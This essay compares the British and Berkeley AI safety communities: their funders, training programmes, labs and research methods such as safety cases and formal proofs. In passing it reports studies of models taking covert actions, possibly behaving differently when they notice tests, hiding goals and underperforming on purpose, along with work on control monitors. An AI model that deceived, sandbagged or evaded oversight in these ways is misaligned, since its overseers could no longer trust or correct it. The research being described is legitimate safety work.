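AISI wrote the Alignment Project's research agenda and oversees the choice of projects. Besides grants of £50,000 to £1 million, it offers researchers help "in shaping projects" and an expert to discuss ideas with, so its influence continues after the award. OpenAI said its contribution would not affect which projects AISI chose, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) linked the donations to questions about digital sovereignty, or whether a country controls the technology it relies on.

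OpenAI probably had little need to interfere. Mia Glaese, one of its vice-presidents for research, said the project "complements our internal alignment work". The advisory board also makes a radical break with American research unlikely. Its seven members include Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research; Shafi Goldwasser, who works at a research institute at the University of California, Berkeley; and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. None is listed at a British university. Advisers don't necessarily decide who gets funded, but a government trying to build a separate British school of thought would surely have included someone from Oxford or Cambridge.

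ARIA works differently, because it gives individual programme directors wide freedom. David Dalrymple, an American, designed its Safeguarded AI programme, which seeks mathematical guarantees that AI systems will behave safely. He had worked at FHI and published an early version of the plan on LessWrong in December 2022. ARIA funded this approach on a scale that Coefficient Giving had not, but the idea came from someone with roots in both Oxford and the online community associated with Berkeley.

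The systemic safety grants are the best sign of a separate British agenda. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, reports that they support research on what happens when hospitals, energy grids and other services come to rely on AI. Ministers responsible for those services have an interest in this research, and few Berkeley groups do it. But the 20 grants, worth up to £200,000 each, total less than OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project.

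### Has public money bought independence?

Public money has made some British researchers less dependent on donors. AISI's annual budget of £66 million is more than twice what SFF recommended in grants worldwide in 2025, and its staff would keep their jobs if Coefficient Giving stopped funding work in London. They depend instead on ministers, who could also withdraw support. GovAI and LISA still rely heavily on philanthropy, so the people who have gained independence from donors are mainly those inside government.

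There is less evidence that the money has changed what British researchers study. Foundational and strategic work fell from 67% of the history's recorded events to 6%, but British ministers can't have started that shift, because researchers had already turned to experiments on real models by 2020 and 2021, before the government began spending. Still, if the government had wanted to preserve what was distinctive about British AI safety, it could have rescued Oxford's longtermist philosophy. FHI and the Global Priorities Institute both closed while public spending on AI safety was rising.

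Research on a subject can grow without much grant money. The history lists only about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, yet the number of papers it counts on the subject rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Company salaries, which the grant totals leave out, probably paid for much of that work. If so, neither Coefficient Giving nor the British government can take much credit for the growth of one of the field's largest subjects.

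Britain has mostly funded an agenda that its researchers already shared with the Bay Area, though ARIA's programme and the systemic safety grants are partial exceptions. But the funding has also given a British institution, AISI, some of the power that American funders have over London researchers. More than 700 teams applied to the Alignment Project without success, and many must have adapted their plans to AISI's list of topics. Some will have kept the new plans and sought money elsewhere.

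## Training programmes, company laboratories and the movement of researchers

Mentors teach people how to come up with the research proposals that funders choose between. A newcomer can take an introductory course, learn the engineering, win a fellowship, rent a desk and find a job without leaving London. However, two leaders of a Berkeley programme helped set up part of this route, and some of the people who finish it go to work for Californian companies, so it may not produce a separate British school of thought.

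### An introductory course, then ARENA

A common first step is a course from BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit that teaches the basics of AI safety through readings and discussion groups. It grew out of a programme that effective altruists in Cambridge started in 2021. Richard Ngo, who wrote the first curriculum, had worked on safety at DeepMind in London and went on to OpenAI in San Francisco.

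Some people at Berkeley organisations have taken or taught BlueDot courses too, including eight who mention it in their MATS staff profiles. If introductory courses shape what beginners think AI safety is about, these courses give London some influence on Berkeley. The extent of that influence depends on the reading list, because a course full of Berkeley's papers would spread Berkeley's ideas even if it were taught from London.

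Someone who wants a technical job might then apply to the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a five-week course at LISA. Its founder, Callum McDougall, works at Google DeepMind. Participants can spend the first week revising the basics of neural networks. They spend the next three weeks on the internal workings of language models, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and testing models for dangerous abilities, with a week for each. The last week is for a project and careers advice. ARENA had 571 applications for its course in May and June 2026, and 26 people from Britain, the EU, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina finished it.

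ARENA's syllabus mixes Californian and British work and teaches skills that would be useful in either city. Participants study induction heads, a mechanism inside language models that Anthropic researchers described, and a circuit that Redwood researchers found in the small model GPT-2. In 2026 the course added material on AI control, Redwood's speciality. For testing models, though, participants learn to use Inspect, a set of software tools from AISI.

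The guest speakers come mostly from London employers. Neel Nanda and two colleagues from Google DeepMind spoke in January 2026, and people from Apollo and AISI gave careers talks. Participants in the summer course rated the value of being at LISA 9.4 out of 10, and repeatedly said they learned most about the wider field over shared lunches and dinners. People in Berkeley's offices pick up their community's views in much the same way.

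ARENA may strengthen existing views more than it creates new ones. It advertises mainly on the 80,000 Hours job board and in AI safety channels because it wants applicants who already know something about the field. Participants' confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10 over the summer course. The six who had full-time jobs lined up by the end had all received their offers before the course began.

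### MATS in Berkeley and London

MATS pairs new researchers with experienced ones for 10 to 12 weeks, and can then support them for another 6 to 12 months. Its first full-scale programme had 31 fellows and seven mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. The fellows spent five weeks online and then eight weeks in Berkeley. Most of the mentors' organisations were American, but one of them, Aligned AI, is in Oxford. By summer 2025 MATS had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and it still advertised that year's main programme as "operating in Berkeley, California".

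London has since become a second base for the main programme. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors across the two cities. About 2,200 people applied and 108 accepted an offer, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. MATS ran its latest cohort in both cities from September 28 to December 4, 2026.

The published totals for these cohorts don't show how many fellows or mentors were in each city. MATS says only that most fellows work in Berkeley. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, an advert on an effective altruism website, mentions "a few" mentors in Britain, although AI wrote part of it.

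MATS fellows don't freely choose between Berkeley and London, because MATS assigns office space according to their mentor's preference. The Alignment Research Center, for example, wanted its summer fellows in its Berkeley office but said it might take one in London. People can also ask for London because they prefer Britain, and MATS offers it as a fallback to those who can't get an American visa. A fellow may therefore work in London without particularly favouring British ideas.

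Of the 36 scholars in an earlier extension phase, from April to July 2024, 16 worked at LISA in London, 4 at FAR Labs in Berkeley and 16 remotely. MATS explains that scholars could get visas for up to six months of independent research in London, while the United States typically limited foreign visitors to three. In 2024, therefore, a scholar would often spend ten weeks learning the field in Berkeley and then four months finishing a paper in London.

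The ten weeks in Berkeley probably did more to shape a scholar's outlook. In the same review, MATS says that scholars learned about "safety language and culture" during the main programme and finished experiments during the extension. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. One valued "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers" most. Another had absorbed a picture of the field from seminars, other fellows and people at parties.

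These replies are the best evidence that training passes on beliefs as well as skills. The people who chose to reply may have liked MATS more than those who didn't reply. But someone who wanted to flatter the programme would more likely have praised its teaching than described absorbing other people's view of the world.

Mentors also influence which projects fellows consider. At the start of the summer 2026 programme, researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere presented ideas to fellows in one large group of projects. Fellows had about a week to try some out before submitting their preferences. Whoever had proposed a project became its main mentor and made the key decisions. Fellows could also propose their own ideas, but beginners with a week to decide will often choose an expert's idea. MATS says people in this group often end up at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI.

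But British researchers have the same kind of influence through MATS. When it advertised the summer programme, MATS named eleven employers of its mentors, four of which were Google DeepMind, AISI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Apollo. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, has supervised about 60 fellows. The London staff include an affiliated lecturer at Cambridge and a former member of AISI's alignment team who ran the grant process for the Alignment Project. An American can therefore join a Berkeley programme and learn research from people in London.

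MATS could run a better test than anyone has so far of whether the city where fellows work affects their views. Some fellows who want to work in Berkeley go to London only because of visa problems, so MATS could compare changes in their views with changes in the views of Berkeley fellows who have the same mentors. The comparison would be imperfect because visa problems depend on nationality and the groups would be small.

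### LISA and the origins of Apollo Research

Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, two of the founders of MATS, also helped found LISA, and Kidd sits on its board. Connor Campbell, who is also listed in the MATS profiles, chairs BlueDot's board and sits on LISA's. A few people therefore have a say in several stages of a newcomer's route into the field. They are not all Californians, though. Kidd took his doctorate in physics at the University of Queensland.

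LISA's founders wanted the office to be more than a place for Berkeley's overflow. In their announcement, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues promised to guard against groupthink and to support many research agendas so that the agendas wouldn't all fail together. They expected some of the ideas to fail. An office that kept this promise would help independent thinking, because a researcher with an unfashionable idea could find colleagues without first persuading a large laboratory.

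The same announcement describes an admissions process that might work against this. LISA asks for advice and references from MATS mentors, doctoral supervisors and employers, and looks for "cultural fit". Someone with an idea that no MATS mentor likes could still get in with a good reference from a supervisor. But people who have been through MATS start with an advantage, so LISA may end up with varied projects by people who learned to judge research in the same place.

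LISA's events in 2026 drew on both communities. It hosted Tyler Tracy of Redwood on automating research into AI control, and MacAskill for a public conversation. MATS rents its own London office in Central Street from the firm Fora, according to MATS's *Office Manager (London)* (2026). MATS fellows may therefore meet fewer people from outside their programme than they did when they worked at LISA.

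Apollo Research is the clearest case of a British organisation that owes something to a Berkeley programme. Marius Hobbhahn, its chief executive and a former MATS fellow, says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". MATS used this quotation in an advert and presumably chose the most flattering testimonial it had. But an alumnus said almost the same thing in its 2024 survey, and a founder has little reason to credit somebody else for his company.

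Even if Hobbhahn is right, MATS may have had little influence on Apollo's ideas. A programme can introduce people, give them time and make them credible to funders without deciding what they study. Apollo also had ties to London. One of its founders, Lee Sharkey, had worked on interpretability at Conjecture, a London company, and Apollo became a partner of AISI soon after it opened. If Hobbhahn had never gone to MATS, some of the same people might have formed an organisation with similar interests, though perhaps later.

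### Why people stay, and who hires them

Fox and colleagues give visas, partners, family and culture as reasons why people in London who want to work on AI safety don't move to the Bay Area. Only culture suggests that someone might dislike Berkeley's way of doing things, since somebody who stays for a partner's job, for example, may agree with people in Berkeley about everything.

When scholars finished the 2024 extension of MATS, 16 of them, mostly from LISA, answered a survey about their plans. Between 30% and 50% worried about visas or location, including how few jobs there were outside the Bay Area. The worry may be less common now, because AISI and OpenAI have since expanded in London.

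Several British programmes train people for employers in both Britain and the United States. LASR Labs, a fellowship at LISA, reports that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. Their employers include AISI and Apollo in London, as well as Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI have all hired people from LISA. In 2025, alumni of GovAI programmes went to Google DeepMind, AISI and the United States Senate.

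Some of the hiring is very local. The founder of Leap Labs recalls in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* that she hired the company's first full-time researcher, an ARENA graduate, after meeting them in LISA's office. Both worked in London, but Leap began as an offshoot of MATS, the Berkeley programme she had attended.

If British programmes send people to Californian companies, they may be exporting their own standards as well as supplying Berkeley with recruits. LASR Labs presents itself as a good choice for people who want to publish in academia, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from LASR's spring 2025 cohort. ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, planned for two-thirds of its fellows in one round to work on governance or technical governance. Graduates of these programmes may arrive in California used to writing for reviewers or officials. But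 a junior researcher who joins a large team is more likely to adopt its habits than to change them. Writing for reviewers may not be unique to these programmes either, since many scholars from MATS's 2024 extension also published peer-reviewed papers.

### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It had early links to the Berkeley community, since Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Peter Thiel, the Californian investor who became one of its first backers. But DeepMind built its own safety teams in London during the 2010s, before Anthropic existed.

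Leadership of that work is now divided. Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, and Rohin Shah, who leads research on the safety of more advanced systems, both came from Berkeley, where Shah took a doctorate at Russell's centre. London remains important, especially for interpretability. Nanda, McDougall and their colleague Arthur Conmy all taught or spoke at LISA in 2026. Google DeepMind's London office is not an ordinary branch office, though the company's owner is based in Mountain View, about 40 miles from Berkeley.

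Anthropic and OpenAI lead their safety research from San Francisco, and both opened London offices in 2023. OpenAI had about 30 researchers in London in early 2026 and planned to make the city its largest research hub outside the United States, according to Built In's *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London*. Researchers there will work on important parts of OpenAI's most advanced models. Google DeepMind had about 2,000 people in Britain, most of whom didn't work on safety.

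Outsiders do not have good counts of safety staff by city for any of the three companies. Staff in OpenAI's and Anthropic's London offices share an employer, models and internal tools with colleagues in San Francisco, and their priorities presumably change when the company's do. Organisationally, these offices are therefore outposts, regardless of what their staff think about AI risk.

Anthropic also trains newcomers through a fellowship, which has offered mentors from the company and shared workspaces in London and Berkeley. Someone could therefore live in London, study at LISA, take the fellowship and join Anthropic's London office without working for a British organisation after that first course.

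The three companies also compete for the same people. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has said that the company hires directly from Google DeepMind. A researcher who makes that move in London leaves a company with deep British roots for one run from San Francisco, but may keep the same home and friends.

### When people move between the cities

Researchers move in both directions between Britain and the San Francisco Bay Area. Nanda studied mathematics at Cambridge, worked on interpretability at Anthropic in San Francisco and returned to London to lead similar work at Google DeepMind. Sharkey left Apollo in 2025 for Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco that also has a British arm. Researchers also make short visits. FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit, brought more than 200 researchers, policymakers and others together in London in March 2026, according to *London Alignment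 Workshop 2026* (2026).

These examples show plenty of contact, but movement between two communities doesn't necessarily make them more alike. If the people in London who most admire Berkeley's approach move there, and the people in Berkeley who are most tired of it move to London, the average views of the two groups grow further apart even though nobody has changed their mind. Where many MATS fellows work depends on mentors and visas, so this sorting should be weaker among them than among people who choose where to take a permanent job.

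If people do influence each other, a simple model can illustrate how much contact it takes to remove a difference of opinion. The statistician Morris DeGroot described it in "Reaching a Consensus" (1974). In each round, everybody replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's. The numbers below are invented and don't estimate what anyone in London or Berkeley believes.

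Suppose London's average estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe starts at 20% and Berkeley's at 60%. In each round, each group takes 5% of its new view from the other and keeps 95% of its own:

- New London view = 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 22%
- New Berkeley view = 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 20 = 58%

The gap has fallen by a tenth, from 40 percentage points to 36, and it falls by a tenth again in each later round. After 22 rounds it is about four points (0.9²² × 40). Both groups end up close to 40%.

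Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed one assumption in "Social Influence and Opinions" (1990). In their model people go on giving some weight to the view they started with, however often they talk to others. Suppose each group gives 10% of the weight to its own starting view and the other 90% to the average from DeGroot's model. The contact between the cities is almost as heavy as before, but now each round restores a tenth of the original gap:

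New gap = 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 0.9 × old gap

The gap stops shrinking at 4 ÷ 0.19, or about 21 points, where the old and new gaps are equal. About 53% of the original difference remains permanently, with London at 29% and Berkeley at 51%. Heavy exchange erases a difference only if no local influence keeps renewing it.

The model also shows why agreement can't prove that the exchange was equal. If, in DeGroot's version, London instead takes 9% of its view from Berkeley in each round while Berkeley takes only 1% from London, the gap still shrinks by a tenth each time. But the two groups now meet at 56%, and London has done nine-tenths of the moving. To tell an outpost from an equal partner, one would have to know what both groups believed at the beginning.

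Real people don't average their opinions this neatly, and new evidence can change everyone's views at once. Newcomers also join every year with views they got from neither group. Still, the model gives us reason to look for something in London that might have the same effect as that 10%. A governance researcher who briefs officials every month has a regular reason to return to British questions. An interpretability researcher at LISA, who studies the same models as colleagues in Berkeley and asks the same mentors for advice, probably has much less reason to do so.

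## Research methods and schools of thought compared

Researchers who share funders and mentors might still do different research, and the direct way to find out is to compare what they publish. A reader suggested this in 2021 in a comment on an annual review of alignment research by the pseudonymous reviewer Larks, who advises donors on which groups to support and had treated location as one consideration since 2018. The reader thought evidence would be better than general arguments, such as that the Bay Area is expensive and bad for people's thinking. The reader proposed comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind, or Russell's centre with Oxford and DeepMind, and thought enough people had worked in both places to make the results meaningful.

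Larks doubted that a statistical comparison by location would work, because there were few organisations, the data were messy, and the comparison might miss what mattered. Larks also thought the answer would be of little use, because a donor who has read a group's papers learns almost nothing more from knowing where it is based. Location would matter only for qualities that are hard to observe, and nobody could measure those well enough to compare them. The reader agreed with most of this.

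A donor can reasonably ignore location for that reason, but we need to know the effect of location to judge whether British AI safety is distinct. The shortage of organisations is still a serious problem.

### Three matched pairs

Three pairs of organisations that do similar jobs allow a modest comparison. Apollo and METR both test advanced models that other people have built. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both have safety teams inside a company that trains such models. AISI and Redwood both study AI control. The papers below are well-known ones from 2025 and early 2026. Each pair has only one organisation on each side, so a difference between Apollo and METR could reflect their founders' preferences as easily as their locations. Famous papers may also be unrepresentative of everyday work, much of which the companies never publish.

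In "Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" (2025), Apollo and OpenAI trained the model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as hiding information from users. These actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs, though part of the drop may have come from the model noticing more often that it was being tested. In "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" (2025), METR timed skilled people on software tasks, then worked out how long a task could be before a model failed half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR also ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

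Apollo and METR study different subjects, but both give models artificial tasks and count the results. Apollo's work looks no more like conventional science than METR's, which counts against the idea that the British are the more academic side. METR's randomised trial would fit easily into an economics department. The two communities also share tools. METR moved its tests onto Inspect, AISI's testing software, when it updated its estimates in January 2026.

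Work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic appears to offer stronger evidence of two cultures. In March 2025, within days of each other, their interpretability teams published very different assessments of methods that break a model's internal activity into simpler features. Google DeepMind's team found that one such method, the sparse autoencoder, was worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler statistical technique, and said it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Anthropic's "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" used a related method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers. In one example, the model chose a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it. Anthropic's team found the results satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

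The London-led team wanted to see a method beat a simple alternative at a useful task, while the San Francisco team counted a detailed explanation of individual cases as progress. This difference over what makes good evidence affected what each team did next.

However, the disagreement is probably between research groups, including groups within one company, rather than between cities. In the same month, other Anthropic researchers published a test in the spirit of the London team's work. They trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which couldn't see the model's internals or its training data, failed. Nanda, who leads the London team, had also worked on interpretability at Anthropic.

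AISI and Redwood are hard to compare because they keep writing papers together. "How to Evaluate Control Measures for LLM Agents?" (2025), with authors from AISI, Apollo and Redwood, describes five hypothetical models of increasing ability and what testers would have to show before anyone relied on control measures for each. Another 2025 paper, "Chain of Thought Monitorability", urges developers to keep models' written reasoning readable so people can check it for bad intentions. Its first two authors worked at AISI and Apollo, and their co-authors included people from METR, Redwood, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Co-signing a position paper shows that people agree, but it shows less about how they work than a joint experiment would. Still, two London researchers led the writing of a position that much of the Bay Area then endorsed.

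People who map the whole field organise it by research agenda rather than by place. *Methodology*, which explains how a team compiled a review of technical AI safety in 2025, describes sorting work into about 70 agendas. Work in an agenda might share methods, aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The review leaves out policy and misuse, so it would miss a British tradition in governance, but its roughly 800 links would still make a far better sample than three pairs. Someone could add each author's city and check whether it predicts their methods within an agenda, which would partly answer Larks.

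### From oil platforms to language models

The best candidate for a British method is the safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). It became much more prominent after an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, on July 6, 1988, killing 167 people. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended requiring every operator to make a safety case for each of its installations.

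Regulations that followed in 1992 required operators to show the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, that they had adequate systems for managing safety and had reduced the risk to workers from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation without a case that the HSE had accepted. Operators had to work out what could go wrong on their own platform and persuade a sceptical official that they had dealt with it, as the rules didn't specify which equipment to install.

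HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reported evidence of a substantial fall in risk, and put the industry's costs at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of that year. HSE was judging its own rules, although it hired Aberdeen University to interview managers and workers. Nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve gave more credit to the Cullen report. Many managers complained about bureaucracy, and companies often left risk calculations to outside contractors.

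Using a method like this can involve adopting a particular attitude to evidence. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes the use of safety cases as "a shared mindset" about how to manage and demonstrate safety, which comes close to describing an epistemic culture.

To see how a case works for AI, suppose a company wants to release a model and must show that it won't help people carry out serious cyberattacks. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, which the institute wrote with GovAI, would have the company build its case like this:

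- **Main claim.** Releasing the model doesn't create an unacceptable cyber risk.
- **Narrower claims.** Each names an attacker, a method and a target. One might be that the model wouldn't enable somebody without technical skills to find and exploit a flaw in critical national infrastructure. If the model can't manage the easiest attacks, it very probably can't manage harder ones.
- **Argument.** The company chooses hacking exercises to stand in for the real attacks, and uses experts or experiments to explain why a model that fails the exercises would fail at the attacks too.
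- **Evidence.** The company reports the test results, and shows that its testers got the best out of the model and that it wasn't deliberately underperforming.

The argument matters because test results prove less than they seem to. Suppose the model fails an exercise 60 times out of 60. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 4.9% of the time would still fail all 60 about one time in 20. An attacker who used such a model 100 times would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The company therefore has to explain why attackers couldn't keep trying, or why the exercise is so much easier than a real attack that an occasional success wouldn't matter.

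AISI warns that this kind of case works only for models well below the dangerous level. As a model's scores approach that level, the company would also have to show that its safeguards work.

### Who made it a method for AI

AISI announced its safety case programme in August 2024, using a definition from the Ministry of Defence. But five months earlier, an American-led team had published *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a detailed framework for AI that described the inability argument and three others for more capable models. A developer could argue that monitoring and other controls would stop a model from doing harm, or that the model reliably behaves as intended. For very advanced systems, the developer might have to rely on assessments from AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts.

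Under their framework, a developer describes what it plans to release, lists the unacceptable outcomes and justifies its assumptions about how people will use the system. It then divides the system into parts and assesses the risks from each part and from their interactions. Suppose the highest acceptable chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, an example threshold from the paper. If three parts each carry a separate risk of 0.05%, each is below the limit alone, but together they exceed it at about 0.15%.

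Clymer and colleagues listed affiliations with Columbia, Harvard, Cambridge and the Center for AI Policy, a Washington think tank. They drew their diagrams in a notation they described as a British standard. AISI's researchers then built directly on their framework, according to Feakins and colleagues. The method therefore passed from British heavy industry to a mostly American group of authors and back to a British institute. AISI might well have adopted the method anyway, since the ministry's definition was already available. Its programme was international from the start, and its named partners included Redwood, Apollo, GovAI and two leading AI companies.

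The most thorough criticism of the result comes from Britain. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York contrast an "alignment" approach to safety cases with the older "assurance" approach of safety engineers. In their view, the alignment approach concentrates on testing a finished model just before release, whereas engineers gather evidence from the first design decisions until the system is retired. People trust an aircraft engine because of careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the case. They also complain that one claim in AISI's cyber template rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two.

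The York researchers have an obvious interest in defending their own discipline, and AISI had already conceded part of their point by calling its template a proof of concept and saying that a full case would also cover staff training and the company's safety culture. Even so, in this dispute AISI is on the same side as the American authors and against other British researchers. If safety cases belong to a distinctively British epistemic culture, that culture is based in places like York.

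### The American reaction

Some of the method's American users have since become less keen on it. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a forum post that collects experts' opinions, quotes Clymer advising against the term "safety case" in the United States because Americans associate it with hundreds of pages of nuclear paperwork and with European regulation. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt worried that researchers who set out to argue that a model is safe will reason badly. Shlegeris, also at Redwood, thought the field spent too much time on situations in which companies would accept expensive precautions.

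Much of this apparent disagreement between London and Berkeley is about politics. A safety case has force when somebody can reject it, as HSE could reject an oil company's. Shlegeris doubts that anyone will have that power over AI companies in time, and would rather find cheap measures that a reluctant company might adopt. He and Clymer nevertheless wrote a sketch of a safety case for AI control with AISI researchers in 2025. Clymer said that thinking about safety cases had improved his understanding of the risks, especially of failures too rare to appear in tests.

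Anthropic's policy has moved in a similar direction. In October 2024 the company described its way of evaluating models as "inspired by safety case methodologies" (quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*). Its policy later required an "affirmative case", which is similar to a safety case, once a model could do the work of a junior researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that point, but admitted that it was becoming hard to be sure, and published a report on the risk of sabotage. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy and dropped the requirement. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months.

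A safety case has to conclude that a system is safe enough, whereas a Risk Report can conclude that the risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still explain why the company is going ahead. Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI from London in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, started out with a rather negative view but ended up more positive, because they preferred honesty about what a company will do to a promise that it won't keep. They still worried that Anthropic was assessing its own work. They didn't defend the safety case as such, even though GovAI had helped AISI write its safety case template.

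### Proofs in place of tests

Safeguarded AI, the ARIA programme that Dalrymple designed, requires stronger evidence than most safety cases contain. Dalrymple's original plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, was to keep a powerful AI contained and use it to produce narrower tools, each with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee consists of a mathematical model of how the tool's surroundings behave (the world model), a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a proof certificate showing that the tool will meet the specification if the world model is right.

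Suppose an AI has designed a controller for a small power grid, and *x* is the grid's deviation from its target frequency, in any convenient unit.

- **World model.** Each minute, *x* changes by the controller's correction and by an unpredictable disturbance of at most 1 in either direction.
- **Specification.** *x* must always stay between −3 and 3.
- **Controller.** Each minute, it removes half of the deviation.
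- **Certificate.** If *x* is between −2 and 2, halving it gives a number between −1 and 1. The disturbance can then move it no further than −2 or 2. So if *x* starts in that range it never leaves, and the range is inside the limits.

Anybody can check this without trusting the AI that designed the controller. Certificates for real systems are much harder to find, especially when the controller is a neural network, but checking one is still far easier than finding it. The weak point is the world model. If a storm causes a disturbance of 3, *x* can go from 2 to 4 in a minute (half of 2, plus 3). The grid would then break its limits even though the proof was correct. ARIA has funded work on real grids, including a project by two Oxford professors that the University of Oxford (2025) described as a way to give operators confidence in AI control.

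Britain has a long tradition of proving things about computer programs. Tony Hoare, later a professor at Oxford, published a logic for doing so in 1969, and Robin Milner built an influential proof system in Edinburgh in the 1970s. But the case for applying such methods to AI safety came from an international group. Dalrymple is the first author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), which sets out the general approach, and his co-authors include Russell and another Berkeley professor, Sanjit Seshia. The programme also takes encouragement from American military research, in which verified software on a crewed helicopter withstood sustained attack. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, co-wrote an account of that research.

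The programme has changed a great deal since 2024. Nora Ammann is now its director and Dalrymple is an adviser. Ammann's new statement of its aims, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), explains that AI had advanced faster than expected. ARIA therefore cancelled a plan to spend £18 million on specialised machine learning and put the money into tools that any AI could use to write and check proofs. Ammann also thought countries had become less likely to agree soon to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks for such guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme is also turning from power grids and other physical systems towards cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects, though existing projects on physical systems will run to completion. The programme ends in late 2027.

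Ammann linked to METR's January 2026 estimates and an Epoch AI index to show how fast AI was advancing. Measurements made in Berkeley therefore helped to redirect British public money. ARIA was responding to evidence rather than following an American funder or head office, so it wasn't quite behaving like an outpost.

ARIA requires proof where the main Berkeley groups accept tests. This is the clearest difference in standards of evidence between any British programme and those groups, but ARIA differs just as much from most London groups. Apollo relies on tests, as does AISI for current models, and AISI has listed whether formal proofs can work at all for the most advanced models as an open question.

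### What 59 leaders believed

In February 2026, leading figures in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a small conference, the Summit on Existential Security, and 59 of them agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The median respondent thought there was an even chance that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

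The organisers' published results don't compare countries, and Larks's worry about small samples would apply if they did. The answers had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. If 20 of the respondents were British and 30 American, for example, the groups' average estimates would have to differ by about 14 points before one could be fairly confident that the gap wasn't due to chance. A survey this size could easily miss a moderate difference between the two cultures, though it could detect a very large one.

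When asked about priorities, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, the strongest agreement on any risk. Respondents also wanted more work on "better futures", the theme of MacAskill's essays. Both subjects were prominent in Forethought's work from 2025. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of misaligned AI taking over, traditionally the main concern in Berkeley.

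In the survey, an international group of leaders favoured more resources for two of Oxford's main recent themes within about a year of Forethought's essays on them. If British AI safety were only an outpost of Berkeley, few ideas would travel in this direction. The survey doesn't prove that Forethought persuaded anyone, since political events alone could have made people worry about seizures of power, and a vote for more resources doesn't mean that anybody in Berkeley has changed jobs.

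The respondents also gave high priority to advocacy and to policy and governance. Asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only about 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14, perhaps because they thought it already had enough money. Still, the widespread interest in government in this group suggests that such interest isn't peculiar to the British.

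### An argument about who was invited

One critic objected that the organisers had selected people who largely shared "EA/Constellation/Trajan House" views. The organisers' reading list also included memos by influential members of that circle in favour of work on AI-enabled takeovers. The critic thought the invited group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, so the survey mostly amplified views that were already prominent.

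An organiser accepted that the description of the group was fair for an event about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had much effect. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos got the most attention, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading any. Someone else pointed out that leaders in AI safety are bound to be worried about AI, because people who aren't worried don't take those jobs.

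The critic's label is evidence that the British and Berkeley communities are intellectually close. It joins Constellation, the Berkeley office, and Trajan House, the Oxford one, with a slash. The critic was complaining about uniformity and treated the people in both offices as having one set of views, and the organiser didn't object. An insider who saw a large intellectual gap between the two offices would be unlikely to group them this way.

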